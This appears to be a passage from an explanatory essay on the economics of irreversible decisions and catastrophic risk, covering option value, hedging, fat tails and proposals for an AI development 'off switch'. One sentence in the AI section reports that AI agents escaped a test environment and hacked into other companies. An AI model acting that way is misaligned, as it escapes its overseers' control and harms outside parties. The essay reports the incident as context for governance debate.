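Dixit and Pindyck's measure gives a quicker rule because a positive value always means "wait", but a value of zero can mean "now" or "never". With only the fallible test, the measure is zero both at L = 100, where the decision maker should deploy at once, and at L = 10,000, where she should never deploy. Traeger recommends Dixit and Pindyck's measure as a decision rule, and the other two for showing how much of the value of waiting comes from learning and how much from delay itself. In its guide to cost-benefit analysis, the OECD accepts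 his conclusion that the environmental and financial values are distinct but related.

Both approaches lead to the same decision about when to act if applied correctly. The dispute matters because the two numbers can differ so much that a reader learns little from "the option value is positive" without knowing which one the speaker means.

### Waiting until benefits exceed costs by a set multiple

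A two-period model is enough to show why waiting can be worthwhile, but many decisions can be put off repeatedly. McDonald and Siegel begin with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would damage the ecology irreparably, but a decision not to build can be reversed next year. They conclude that the government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain margin, which they calculate.

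In their simplest model, a firm can pay a fixed cost F at any time to obtain a project worth V. The value V fluctuates at random, with an average growth rate α and a variance σ² per year, and the firm discounts at a rate ρ, which is greater than α. The calculation has three steps:

1. The firm chooses a threshold C and invests the first time V reaches it, for a gain of C − F.
2. Because that gain arrives later, today's value is smaller. On average, one dollar received when V reaches C is worth (V/C)^k dollars now, where k is the positive solution of ρ = ½σ²k(k − 1) + αk.
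3. The opportunity is therefore worth (C − F) × (V/C)^k. A higher threshold brings a larger gain but a longer wait, and the best balance is C = F × k/(k − 1).

Since k is greater than 1, the threshold is always higher than the cost. If the variance is 0.02 (typical movements of about 14 percent a year), the discount rate is 2 percent and average growth is zero, then k = 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If V equals F today, investing immediately gains nothing, but the right to invest later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. Choosing a threshold of 1.5 or 3 times the cost instead of 2 would lower this only to about 22 cents.

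A higher variance increases the multiple, while a higher discount rate lowers it, as does a risk that the opportunity will suddenly disappear, for example because a rival takes it first. In McDonald and Siegel's model, this risk adds to the discount rate, much as the hazard of a disaster does. If the opportunity has a 4 percent chance of disappearing each year, k rises to 3 and the multiple falls from 2 to 1.5.

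The running example also happens to give a multiple of 2. At L = 245, where deploying and waiting are equally good, the total expected benefit of 9.8 is twice the expected loss of 4.9. The multiple is 2 because learning takes one of two equally beneficial periods. If the benefits lasted ten periods and learning still took one, deploying at once would require expected benefits ten times the expected loss. A short delay gives up little of a long stream of benefits, so even a very promising technology can be worth delaying briefly if waiting will really provide the answer.

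### Why only bad news favours waiting

In 1983, the economist Ben Bernanke described what he called the bad news principle. When a firm is deciding whether to invest now or wait, only the possible bad news matters, because only bad news would make it regret having invested. If the news turns out to be good, the firm would still want to have invested, and waiting costs it some earnings.

Suppose a safe technology in the running example yields 50 in the second period instead of 5. At L = 300, deploying now is then worth 47.9, and waiting to learn whether the technology is safe is worth 49. The gain from waiting is still 1.1, even though the good outcome is far better. Raising L from 300 to 400, with the original benefits, increases the gain from 1.1 to 3.1.

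The principle applies to the choice between acting now and waiting, but not to the choice between waiting and giving up. At L = 1,000, where deploying now is ruled out, the whole 4.9 from waiting comes from the possibility of good news. Advocates and opponents of a technology can therefore both have a reason to wait for the same research, though they hope to learn different things from it.

The principle also assumes that an investor who waits can still take advantage of good news when it comes. If waiting itself does irreversible harm, news of a missed opportunity matters too.

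### Where the comparison with financial options fails

McDonald and Siegel's simplest model is mathematically identical to valuing a call option on a dividend-paying stock when the option never expires. But decisions about catastrophic risks lack several of the features that make financial options easy to value.

The method for pricing stock options doesn't work for the ability to decide later about an untested technology, because no one trades the underlying asset. Traders can price a stock option without agreeing about the company's prospects because a changing mixture of the stock and borrowed money reproduces the option's payoffs, so the option must cost as much as the mixture. *Valuing Oil Properties* contrasts this method with decision analysis, which uses subjective probabilities and utilities. An oil company can at least consult the price of oil, but no security's price tracks the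 chance that an untested technology will cause a disaster.

There is also no agreed figure for volatility. Analysts can estimate how much a share price varies from its history, but a disaster that has never happened has no such record. In the example with a multiple of 2, cutting volatility, the typical yearly movement, from 14 to 7 percent lowers the multiple to about 1.4, and doubling it to 28 percent raises the multiple to about 3.7. The formula also assumes that values change gradually, but a catastrophic flaw may give no clear sign before it causes a catastrophe.

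Finally, humanity has only one world, so it cannot diversify away the risk of its own destruction. In the 1986 version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel assume that the investors who value the option are well diversified. Such investors can accept a loss on one factory because they own shares in many others.

These problems affect the pricing formulas more than the idea of an option. An analyst can use a decision tree to value a later choice without market prices, as long as someone is willing to state the probabilities. The result depends on those judgments, but others can see and dispute them. Freeman and Groom's recommendation to use real options methods for extinction and lock-in is therefore easier to follow with a tree than with a formula from finance.

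### Paying for the first stage of research

So far, uncertainty has been a reason to hold back, because the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. But in research, people often have to start the work to find out whether it will succeed. Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman showed in 1981 that the first stage of such a project can be worth funding even when the project as a whole looks like a loss.

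Take the technology at L = 1,000, where a perfect test that gives its answer immediately would be worth 9.8. Suppose that no such test exists, that developing one would cost 4, and that the attempt has a 30 percent chance of success. Someone who must commit to the whole project should turn it down:

0.3 × 9.8 − 4 = −1.06.

Now suppose that the first stage costs 0.5 and shows whether the method can work, while the remaining stage costs 3.5. The laboratory continues only if the method is workable, so it pays the larger sum only 30 percent of the time. The project is then worth

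−0.5 + 0.3 × (9.8 − 3.5) = 1.39.

The total cost and the chance of success are the same as before, but the funder can now stop after the first stage. That stage would be worth funding at any price below 1.89.

In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck explains when uncertainty favours starting a project and when it favours waiting. He distinguishes technical uncertainty, which a firm can resolve only by doing the work, from uncertainty about the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the project goes ahead. A firm that is unsure about next year's steel price may gain by waiting, but it can't find out whether its design will work that way.

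A first stage has to be informative as well as cheap. If the pilot study approved every workable method but also half of the unworkable ones, the laboratory would pay for the second stage 65 percent of the time, and the value of the staged project would fall from 1.39 to about 0.17. If the laboratory continued whatever the pilot study found, the value would again be −1.06.

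## Should one hedge now or wait to learn more?

People have to pay for a hedge before they know whether they will need it. In the examples so far, holding back was the cautious choice and acting was irreversible. With a hedge, acting is the cautious choice, but it is still irreversible because the money is gone even if the danger turns out not to exist.

In the running example with L = 1,000, suppose that nobody can prevent deployment. A recall system, which withdraws the technology quickly, costs 4 and would cut the loss from 1,000 to 200 if the technology is dangerous. Building it now reduces the expected loss by 0.02 × 800 = 16, for a net gain of 12.

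The alternative is to wait for a warning and build the system only then. If w is the chance that a warning comes early enough, waiting gains w × 0.02 × (800 − 4), or 15.92w. Waiting gains nothing if there is never a warning, but it is the better plan if a warning is guaranteed, because 98 percent of the time nobody has to pay for the system. The two plans are equally good when w is about 75 percent, or about 25 percent if the system costs 12 instead of 4.

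### Sunk costs and lasting damage

In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) describes two reasons for caution in climate policy when people expect to learn more, and they favor opposite actions. A society may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary.

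In an earlier model by Kolstad, in which the pollutant never decays, faster learning lowers first-period emissions if spending on pollution control is recoverable, but could raise or lower them if some of that spending is sunk. Pindyck (1998) summarizes this result in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* and then asks whether irreversible pollution or irreversible spending matters more.

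In Pindyck's main numerical example, firms emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock decays each year. Permanently ending emissions would cost an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton in the air does $20 of damage a year, but this figure changes at random, typically by about 20 percent a year. The discount rate is 4 percent.

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should end emissions once the damage exceeds $16 a ton, which it already does. Pindyck finds that society should wait until the damage reaches $32, because acting today would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, while the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. If the damage typically changes by 40 percent a year, the threshold rises to almost $60.

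In this model, the benefit of delaying sunk costs outweighs the benefit of limiting lasting pollution, even when the pollution is permanent. Adopting the policy commits society to its whole cost, while waiting a month adds only a month's emissions. In another version, the stock of pollution changes at random and never decays, and damage rises with the square of the stock. Without the random changes, society should act immediately, whatever the stock. With typical yearly random changes of 1 million tons, it should wait until the stock reaches 6.74 million tons, and with changes of 4 million tons, until it reaches 16.21 million.

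This result does not apply directly to a sudden disaster. Damage in Pindyck's model builds up gradually, so a society that starts late pays more but can still act, whereas in the recall example it may have nothing left to save. Pindyck also assumes that all policy costs are sunk, which he concedes may be extreme. He reports that Kolstad, in another model, found temporary emission cuts better than permanent ones, which is a reason to prefer protection that can be scaled back.

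### Epstein's condition

In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition under which the prospect of learning should make the first step more cautious. Let x be the size of a risky first step and p the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Let V(x, p) be the expected value of the best plan from the second period onwards, and let Vₓ be the rate at which V changes as x increases. In the version given in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), better information always makes the best first step smaller if Vₓ is concave in p and larger if Vₓ is convex in p.

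A concave function bends downwards, so its average falls when its inputs spread out around the same mean. Learning spreads out beliefs in this way. Suppose the probability of danger is 2 percent before the research. If the research reveals the truth, that probability will become either 0 or 100 percent, but its average will still be 2 percent. When Vₓ is concave, this spread lowers the expected future value of a larger first step.

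The running example meets the condition for caution. Let x be the share of users who get the technology in the first period, and let benefits and losses be proportional to x. Deploying to everyone else in the second period is worth X = 5(1 − p) − Lp. Those who already have the technology keep it whatever the sign of X, while the rest get it only if X is positive. So Vₓ equals X when X is negative and 0 otherwise, and is therefore concave in p.

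At L = 300, the prospect of learning the truth lowers the average of Vₓ from −1.1 to 0.02 × (−300) = −6. The first period's expected benefit of 4.9 is too small to offset this −6, which is why waiting for the truth was the better plan.

For the recall system, learning has the opposite effect. As the chance of a timely warning rises from 0 to 100 percent, building it now goes from 12 better than waiting to 3.92 worse. The prospect of learning therefore makes people more careful about deploying the technology and less willing to build protection against it early.

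Many real problems are harder to classify because an early choice affects later welfare directly as well as limiting later options. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions. They then adapted an existing climate model to include learning and irreversibility, and found that for most parameter values, society should cut emissions less today if it expects better information about the damage than if it does not.

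### How attitudes to risk change the answer

Gollier and colleagues ask when economics supports the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The researchers compare two economies that face the same risk today, but in only one of them will scientists learn more about it.

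In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage comes in the second period and depends on consumption in both periods. If c₁ and c₂ are the amounts consumed, x is the unknown toxicity and δ is the fraction of early consumption that remains toxic, people are left in the second period with

c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂).

They choose c₁ before the research and c₂ after it. The question is whether better research should make them consume less at the start.

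The answer depends on relative risk aversion (γ), which measures how strongly people dislike gambles over a proportion of what they have. Someone with a γ of 1 is indifferent to an even-odds bet that would either double or halve her consumption, and someone with a higher γ turns it down. When γ is constant, Gollier and colleagues find that the prospect of better information reduces early consumption of the suspect good only if γ is below 1. It has no effect if γ is 1, and if γ is above 1 people should consume more of the good while they wait.

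It seems odd that more cautious people should take fewer early precautions. Gollier and colleagues explain it with two opposing effects:

- **The wealth effect.** Better information lets people consume freely if the good is safe and cut back if it is toxic. They expect to be better off later, so they have less reason to make sacrifices now.
- **The precautionary effect.** People who will act on new findings face a more variable future, because their exposure will depend on what they learn. Prudent people respond to a riskier future by putting more aside for it, which here means consuming less of the good now.

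The wealth effect grows with absolute risk aversion, A, and the precautionary effect with absolute prudence, P, which measures how much people save in response to risk. Better information leads to earlier prevention only if P is larger than 2A. With constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption c, A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Raising γ strengthens both effects, but the wealth effect grows faster.

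Irreversibility adds a third effect, which favours caution. In a numerical example, research can move the probability of high toxicity from 50 percent to either 70 or 30 percent. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of this research reduces early consumption from 10 units to 4. If people also cannot remove toxic material faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. When γ is 2, the irreversibility effect and the net effect of risk attitudes have opposite influences on early consumption, so better information can raise or lower it.

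Estimates of γ vary too widely to be much help. Gollier and colleagues report a range from 0.1 to 100, and it would take a value of around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Most people would probably refuse the bet that doubles or halves their consumption, which suggests a value above 1.

The running example includes only the irreversibility effect. The wealth and precautionary effects are absent because the example's units already measure how good or bad an outcome is and its payoffs rise in proportion to the scale of deployment.

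Economists still disagree about how widely that effect holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds more widely than some earlier results suggested, including when people can choose any level of investment. Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to stay flexible under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" because other effects can outweigh the irreversibility effect. Deciding whether to pay for protection now therefore requires estimates of the costs as well as an argument from irreversibility.

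### Acting first and learning later

Several climate studies made such estimates by choosing a first step and allowing for a correction after scientists had learned more. *A Sequential-Decision Strategy for Abating Climate Change* (Hammitt, Lempert and Schlesinger, 1992) compares moderate and aggressive emission cuts over an initial ten-year period, after which policymakers learn how sensitive the climate is and choose the cheapest way to stay within a limit on warming. According to Pindyck's summary of the study, waiting for more information may be better under some conditions.

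In *To Hedge or Not Against an Uncertain Climate Future?*, Yohe, Andronova and Schlesinger (2004) considered a policy that begins in 2005 and can change in 2035, when decision makers learn the climate's sensitivity and what warming limit to aim for. A modest tax starting at about $10 per ton of carbon, or $2.70 per ton of carbon dioxide, had lower expected costs than doing nothing for 30 years. Doing nothing risked a much more expensive correction later, and could make the strictest limits impossible to meet if the climate proved very sensitive.

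Assuming that everything becomes clear on a known date favours waiting, because in practice research may still be inconclusive in 2035. Even under that assumption, a small emissions tax looked worthwhile. The first emissions cuts are usually the cheapest, and a sudden change forces firms to scrap equipment early. Starting modestly therefore wastes little if the danger is small and saves a lot if it is large.

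*Declining CO₂ price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) reached a more urgent conclusion by changing how risk is modeled. In standard models, a single parameter, γ, sets both how much people dislike risk and how unwilling they are to shift consumption between periods. Raising γ makes people more afraid of a climate disaster but less willing to sacrifice for descendants who will probably be richer, and these two effects can offset each other.

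Daniel and colleagues separated these attitudes, using a method Epstein had helped develop for other purposes. In their model, greater aversion to risk raises the price society should put on carbon. The price starts high and is expected to fall as uncertainty shrinks and technology makes emissions cuts cheaper. In their base case, delaying the price by one year costs more than 2 percent of annual consumption, and the cost grows roughly with the square of the delay. The results are sensitive to the model's inputs, including the assumed probability of extreme damage.

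The two later studies both favour acting before the uncertainty is resolved, but Yohe and colleagues start with a low tax and raise it, while Daniel and colleagues start with a high price and let it fall. Agreeing that one should hedge therefore does not determine how much to spend on the hedge.

### Pricing a hedge

To price the recall system, suppose now that the decision maker can refuse to deploy. Without the system, deployment at L = 1,000 is worth −10.2, so she refuses and gets 0. With a recall system that always works, the loss is 200, and deployment is worth

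9.8 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8

before subtracting the cost of the system. She should pay at most 5.8 for it, although it reduces the expected loss from deployment by 16. The first 10.2 of that reduction only brings deployment level with refusing. If she could not prevent deployment, the system would be worth the full 16 to her.

A real recall might not work. Suppose it fails with probability f when the technology is dangerous, in which case the loss is again 1,000. Deployment is then worth

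9.8 − 0.02 × (200 + 800f) = 5.8 − 16f.

If the system fails 30 percent of the time, deployment is worth only 1.0. If it fails more than about 36 percent of the time, deployment has negative value, even if the system is free.

The decision maker can also combine the recall system with research by waiting one period for the fallible test and then deploying with the system only if the result is clean.

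| Chance that the recall fails | Deploy now with the recall system | Wait for the test, then deploy with the recall system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 40% | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| 100% | −10.2 | 2.4 |

She should hedge and deploy now if the recall fails less than about 12 percent of the time, and otherwise wait for the test. Waiting is much less sensitive to recall failure because the test stops most dangerous technologies before anyone has to recall them.

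Each percentage point of reliability is worth 0.16 to someone who deploys now. Drills that reduced the failure rate from 30 to 10 percent would therefore be worth 3.2, more than three times the value of the unimproved system. Drills would also show whether the 30 percent estimate was right.

### Buying the ability to stop AI development

The most ambitious proposal to hedge against advanced AI is to build the means of stopping its development without yet deciding to stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this an "off switch", which would consist of the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that governments need to halt dangerous AI projects on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default.

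According to MIRI's *Summary* of the report, this would involve governments monitoring and restricting the advanced chips that AI development requires, limiting publication of methods that greatly reduce the need for those chips, and steering key researchers towards safer work. An international agreement would specify which activities were allowed and how to deal with violations.

MIRI wants the world to use the switch, probably for a long halt to frontier development, but it argues that even people who oppose a halt should want the switch to exist. Building it could take years, and a disaster might come without a smaller accident first as a warning. Delay could also make the switch harder to build. The supply chain for advanced chips now depends on few enough points that controlling it looks promising, but MIRI warns that control will become much less promising if the supply chain expands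 first.

These considerations, a long lead time and an unreliable warning, favoured building the recall system early. They also explain how people who disagree about the danger can agree on the hedge. Suppose again that nobody can prevent deployment, the hedge costs 4, and a timely warning has an even chance of coming. Building now is then better than waiting if the probability of danger is above about 1 percent. Someone who puts that probability at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent should both want to build, although they may never agree on when to use the system.

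In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a similar request. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included senior executives. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

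The letter does not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One signer, Dean Ball of OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. The blogger thezvi, who reprints the letter and Ball's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this distinction allowed so many people to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

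The signers were still a small minority of the workforce, at about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to one estimate that thezvi quotes. The timing may also have helped, since OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

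By September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wanted to go further. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the companies to coordinate their pace themselves and described such coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Objections to building an off switch

**Someone may misuse the system.** A system that can monitor and stop AI projects around the world would give great power to whoever controls it. This objection is serious because that power would exist even if AI turned out to be safe. In the recall example, building the system gains 12 if there will be no warning. If the system also created a chance of another disaster with a loss of 1,000, that chance would have to be below 1.2 percent for the system to be worth building.

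Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as "Mid" under their preferred plan, and the plan's other main risks as "Low". They rate the lock-in risk "Mid" if AI is left mostly to companies and "High" if the US races to control the technology. MIRI adds that the danger is greater if one country already dominates AI when the halt begins, and relatively low if many countries build the switch together. These ratings matter a great deal, but they are judgments by advocates of the plan. A switch that covered only the most advanced projects, and that no single government could operate, would be easier to defend than a general power over computing.

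**The switch may fail when needed.** Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the plan's drawbacks. Developers may find ways to train powerful systems with fewer chips, and countries may hide projects or refuse to let others verify compliance. Governments would also have to use the switch in time. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that they do, and an 80 percent chance that the switch then works. The overall chance that it provides protection is only 60 percent.

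The acceptable failure rate for an off switch depends on whether people would deploy the technology without it. In the running example, a 40 percent failure rate is too high to justify deploying a technology that the decision maker would otherwise refuse. If deployment will happen anyway, a switch that fails 40 percent of the time is still worth building, because it prevents an expected loss of 9.6 and costs 4.

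**A hedge may encourage people to take more risk.** Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a decision maker believes that the recall system fails 10 percent of the time, when the true figure is 50 percent. She deploys because she thinks deployment is worth 4.2, but it is really worth −2.2. Without the system she would have refused to deploy and got 0, so she is worse off than if she had no hedge.

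Nate Soares of MIRI argues that the letter "Pacing the Frontier" makes the problem seem manageable by normal techniques because it refers to security measures and oversight. He argues that such measures would be useless against AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. thezvi replies that these measures help somewhat, and that the letter doesn't claim they are enough.

Taking more risk can be reasonable when protection is good. If the recall system always works, the decision maker who deploys because of it gains 5.8. A hedge also adds little risk when people would go ahead without one. In the example, a recall system that fails half the time raises the value of such a deployment by 8, even though its users overrate it. The letter's account of competition suggests that AI companies are more like people who would deploy anyway than people who would refuse without a hedge.

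The objection is strongest against a switch that exists mainly on paper, which would reassure people without protecting them. The letter doesn't specify the tools. The policy analyst Tim Fist suggests starting with transparency, better monitoring by governments and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. thezvi agrees but thinks diplomacy should begin at the same time, because international agreements take longest to reach.

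## What changes when a tiny chance of disaster dominates the calculation?

So far, the loss from a disaster, L, has been a known number. Real disasters vary in size, and nobody knows how bad the worst one could be. If the chance of a loss falls quickly as the loss grows, an analyst can leave out the most extreme cases and still get nearly the right answer. If it falls slowly, those cases may determine the answer almost by themselves.

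### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if its probabilities shrink exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, and fat if they shrink more slowly. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for global warming over this century. The chance of warming by at least T degrees Celsius is e^(−T/2) with the thin tail and (1 + T)^(−4/3) with the fat one.

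| Warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

Pindyck chose the two curves to agree at 4.5 degrees, and neither is a forecast. Between 10 and 20 degrees, the thin-tailed probability falls by a factor of almost 150 and the fat-tailed one by a factor of about 2.4. He knows of no data that could show which kind of distribution is right.

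### The dismal theorem

In Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of extremes, and that they can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He called his result the dismal theorem. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, as a multiple of consumption today. Suppose that its logarithm, y, has a normal distribution, which is thin-tailed. People know the average of y but not its spread.
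2. They estimate the spread from n observations, such as scientific studies. Since they can't rule out a very large spread, they have to average over many normal distributions, some much wider than others. The result is a Student-t distribution, which has a fat tail. Far from the centre, its density shrinks only in proportion to |y|^−(n + k), where k stands for the strength of what people believed beforehand.
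3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If relative risk aversion is constant at γ, the value of an extra unit (its marginal utility) is C^−γ, or e^(−γy). This grows exponentially as y falls, and has no upper limit.
4. Apart from ordinary discounting, a guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth the average of e^(−γy) today. An exponential eventually outgrows any power of y, so the average is infinite.

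More research raises n and makes the tail less fat, but no finite amount of research makes it thin. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything to protect people in the worst futures. Weitzman does not recommend this. He closes the model by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which civilization dies. He ties that minimum to a number v, modelled on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of death. For one person, v is roughly 100 times annual consumption. For civilization it is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how much.

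In the formal version of the theorem, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as v rises, whatever the value of n. In a simpler case, with γ = 2, Weitzman's utility function implies that society should give up as much as qv ÷ (1 + qv) of its consumption to remove a probability q of a catastrophe that ends all life. This share depends heavily on v. If q is 0.5 percent, it is 33 percent when v is 100, 83 percent when v is 1,000 (Weitzman's own example), and 98 percent when v is 10,000.

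### Does a cap on the loss solve the problem?

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of distributions. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he adds that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. On this view, economists must examine the tail in each case, and the mere possibility of a catastrophe does not make their methods useless.

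Pindyck disputes the third step. He argues that marginal utility should become very large, but not infinite, as consumption approaches zero. In his illustration, warming of T degrees reduces consumption from 1 to 1/(1 + T), so with γ = 2 marginal utility is (1 + T)². Its average is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If marginal utility stops rising at some temperature, both averages are finite. Pindyck's formulas then give the following results, where a higher average means that limiting warming is worth more.

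| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Average with thin tail | Average with fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 86% | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| never | | 13.0 | infinite |

With the cap at 6 degrees, the thin-tailed distribution gives society more reason to act, because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck stresses that a fat tail does not always justify spending more.

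But the table also supports Weitzman, because moving the cap from 6 to 20 degrees raises the thin-tailed average by about a sixth and more than doubles the fat-tailed one. Weitzman had already argued in 2009 that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting the loss or cutting off the distribution, but that the answer then depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. Replying in a symposium with Nordhaus and Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities.

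Pindyck seems right about the infinity, and Weitzman about how sensitive the finite answer is. Larger models can help show whether that sensitivity matters in practice. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic damage into such a model. Its estimates of welfare depended strongly on the tails, but under some plausible assumptions the tails did not dominate completely, and the discounting of future welfare still mattered.

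### Tests and hedges when the loss has no limit

In the running example, a clean result from a test with a 10 percent false alarm rate justifies deployment only if the test's miss rate is below 441 ÷ L, where L is the loss from a disaster. If L has no limit, the miss rate must be zero. Even a test that misses only one dangerous technology in a billion is then worth nothing, though a perfect test is still worth 9.8.

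In practice somebody caps L, and the cap determines what the test is worth. The 90/10 test is worth 6.82 if the cap is 1,000 and nothing if the cap is 10,000.

A hedge can become more valuable as the cap rises. If nobody can prevent deployment, a recall system that works even half the time gains value as L grows. If the decision-maker can refuse to deploy, the same unreliable system becomes worthless once L is high enough, because she should refuse with or without it.

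All these results assume that refusing is safe. Suppose instead that refusing leaves a 0.1 percent chance of an equally bad disaster, such as a pandemic that a safe version of the technology would have prevented. If L is very large, the ordinary benefit of 10 hardly matters, and the decision maker should choose whichever act makes disaster less likely. After a clean result from the 90/10 test, the technology still has a 0.23 percent chance of being dangerous, so she should refuse. If the test caught 99 percent of dangerous technologies instead of 90, that chance would be about 0.02 percent, and she should deploy however large L is, even though the test is still imperfect.

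If the loss L were infinite, both acts would have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation could not rank them even though one was ten times as dangerous. An analyst should therefore assign only finite losses, and must also include the disasters that caution might cause.

Weitzman is wary of relying on later corrections. Climate disasters develop slowly, which leaves time to learn, but the climate takes centuries to respond fully to emissions, so a correction may come too late. He recommends studying the extreme cases instead of refining estimates of the most likely ones. He also wants research into emergency measures that could quickly remove much of the risk of extreme outcomes, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere, though he warns that these could have serious side effects.

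### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman lists about half a dozen threats besides climate change that may have fat tails, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. If each one justified giving up most of the world's consumption, society could not pay for them all. Weitzman answers that other dangers are no reason to ignore climate change, and he thinks several of them are better understood or less likely. His answer does not settle how to divide a limited budget among the threats.

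*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society cannot decide which hedges to adopt by comparing the cost and benefit of each one separately. Its first example has two catastrophes, each of which will halve consumption at a known future date unless prevented. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, today and in the future. The example sets γ to 2.

Suppose preventing either of two catastrophes costs 35 percent of consumption. If the other is going to happen anyway, society should be willing to pay up to 40 percent to prevent one, so preventing either passes a cost-benefit test. But total welfare is highest if society prevents only one, at −4.62, compared with −5 if it prevents neither and −4.73 if it prevents both. After giving up 35 percent of its consumption to prevent the first, society would feel the cost of preventing the second more sharply. Preventing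 the second is also worth less because people no longer face two disasters. After paying the full 40 percent to prevent one, society would give up only 33 percent of what remained to prevent the other.

Martin and Pindyck's general model allows for repeated catastrophes at random times. Let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to remove a given type of catastrophe, and τ the share that removing it would actually cost. They convert these into a benefit B and a cost K in units of welfare:

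B = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1.

When γ is above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

When a society removes several catastrophes, the benefits add but the costs multiply, so dealing with the biggest danger first and then deciding about the next can lead to the wrong set. In an example with three catastrophes and γ = 2, removing the worst is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while removing either of the others is worth 37.5 percent and costs 20 percent. If the society can remove only one, it should choose the worst, for a score of 1.33. Removing all three scores 1.37, but the best choice is to remove only the two smaller ones, which scores 1.41.

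Many small hedges together can have the same effect. If removing each of many small catastrophes costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent, society should remove about 17 of them when γ is 2, but only 9 when γ is 3.

Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to rough estimates for seven real dangers. With γ at 2, society should prevent a major pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With γ at 4, it should add a climate catastrophe to the list and drop bioterrorism and storms. In both cases, preventing any one of the seven would be worth more than it costs if considered alone. Martin and Pindyck call some of the inputs speculative, so the lists are a poor guide to policy. But the lists do show that a case for one hedge is incomplete unless it accounts for what else society will be paying for.

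Their model excludes catastrophes with very fat tails to keep welfare finite, so it does not settle the dispute over the dismal theorem. The usual cost-benefit rule still works for ordinary projects that are small compared with the economy and not too numerous.

### Can a large enough stake outweigh any probability?

Philosophers have a more basic disagreement about extreme outcomes. Expected value implies that avoiding even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a loss is worth more than any given benefit, if the loss is large enough. Many people think it is a mistake to let such a remote possibility determine the choice.

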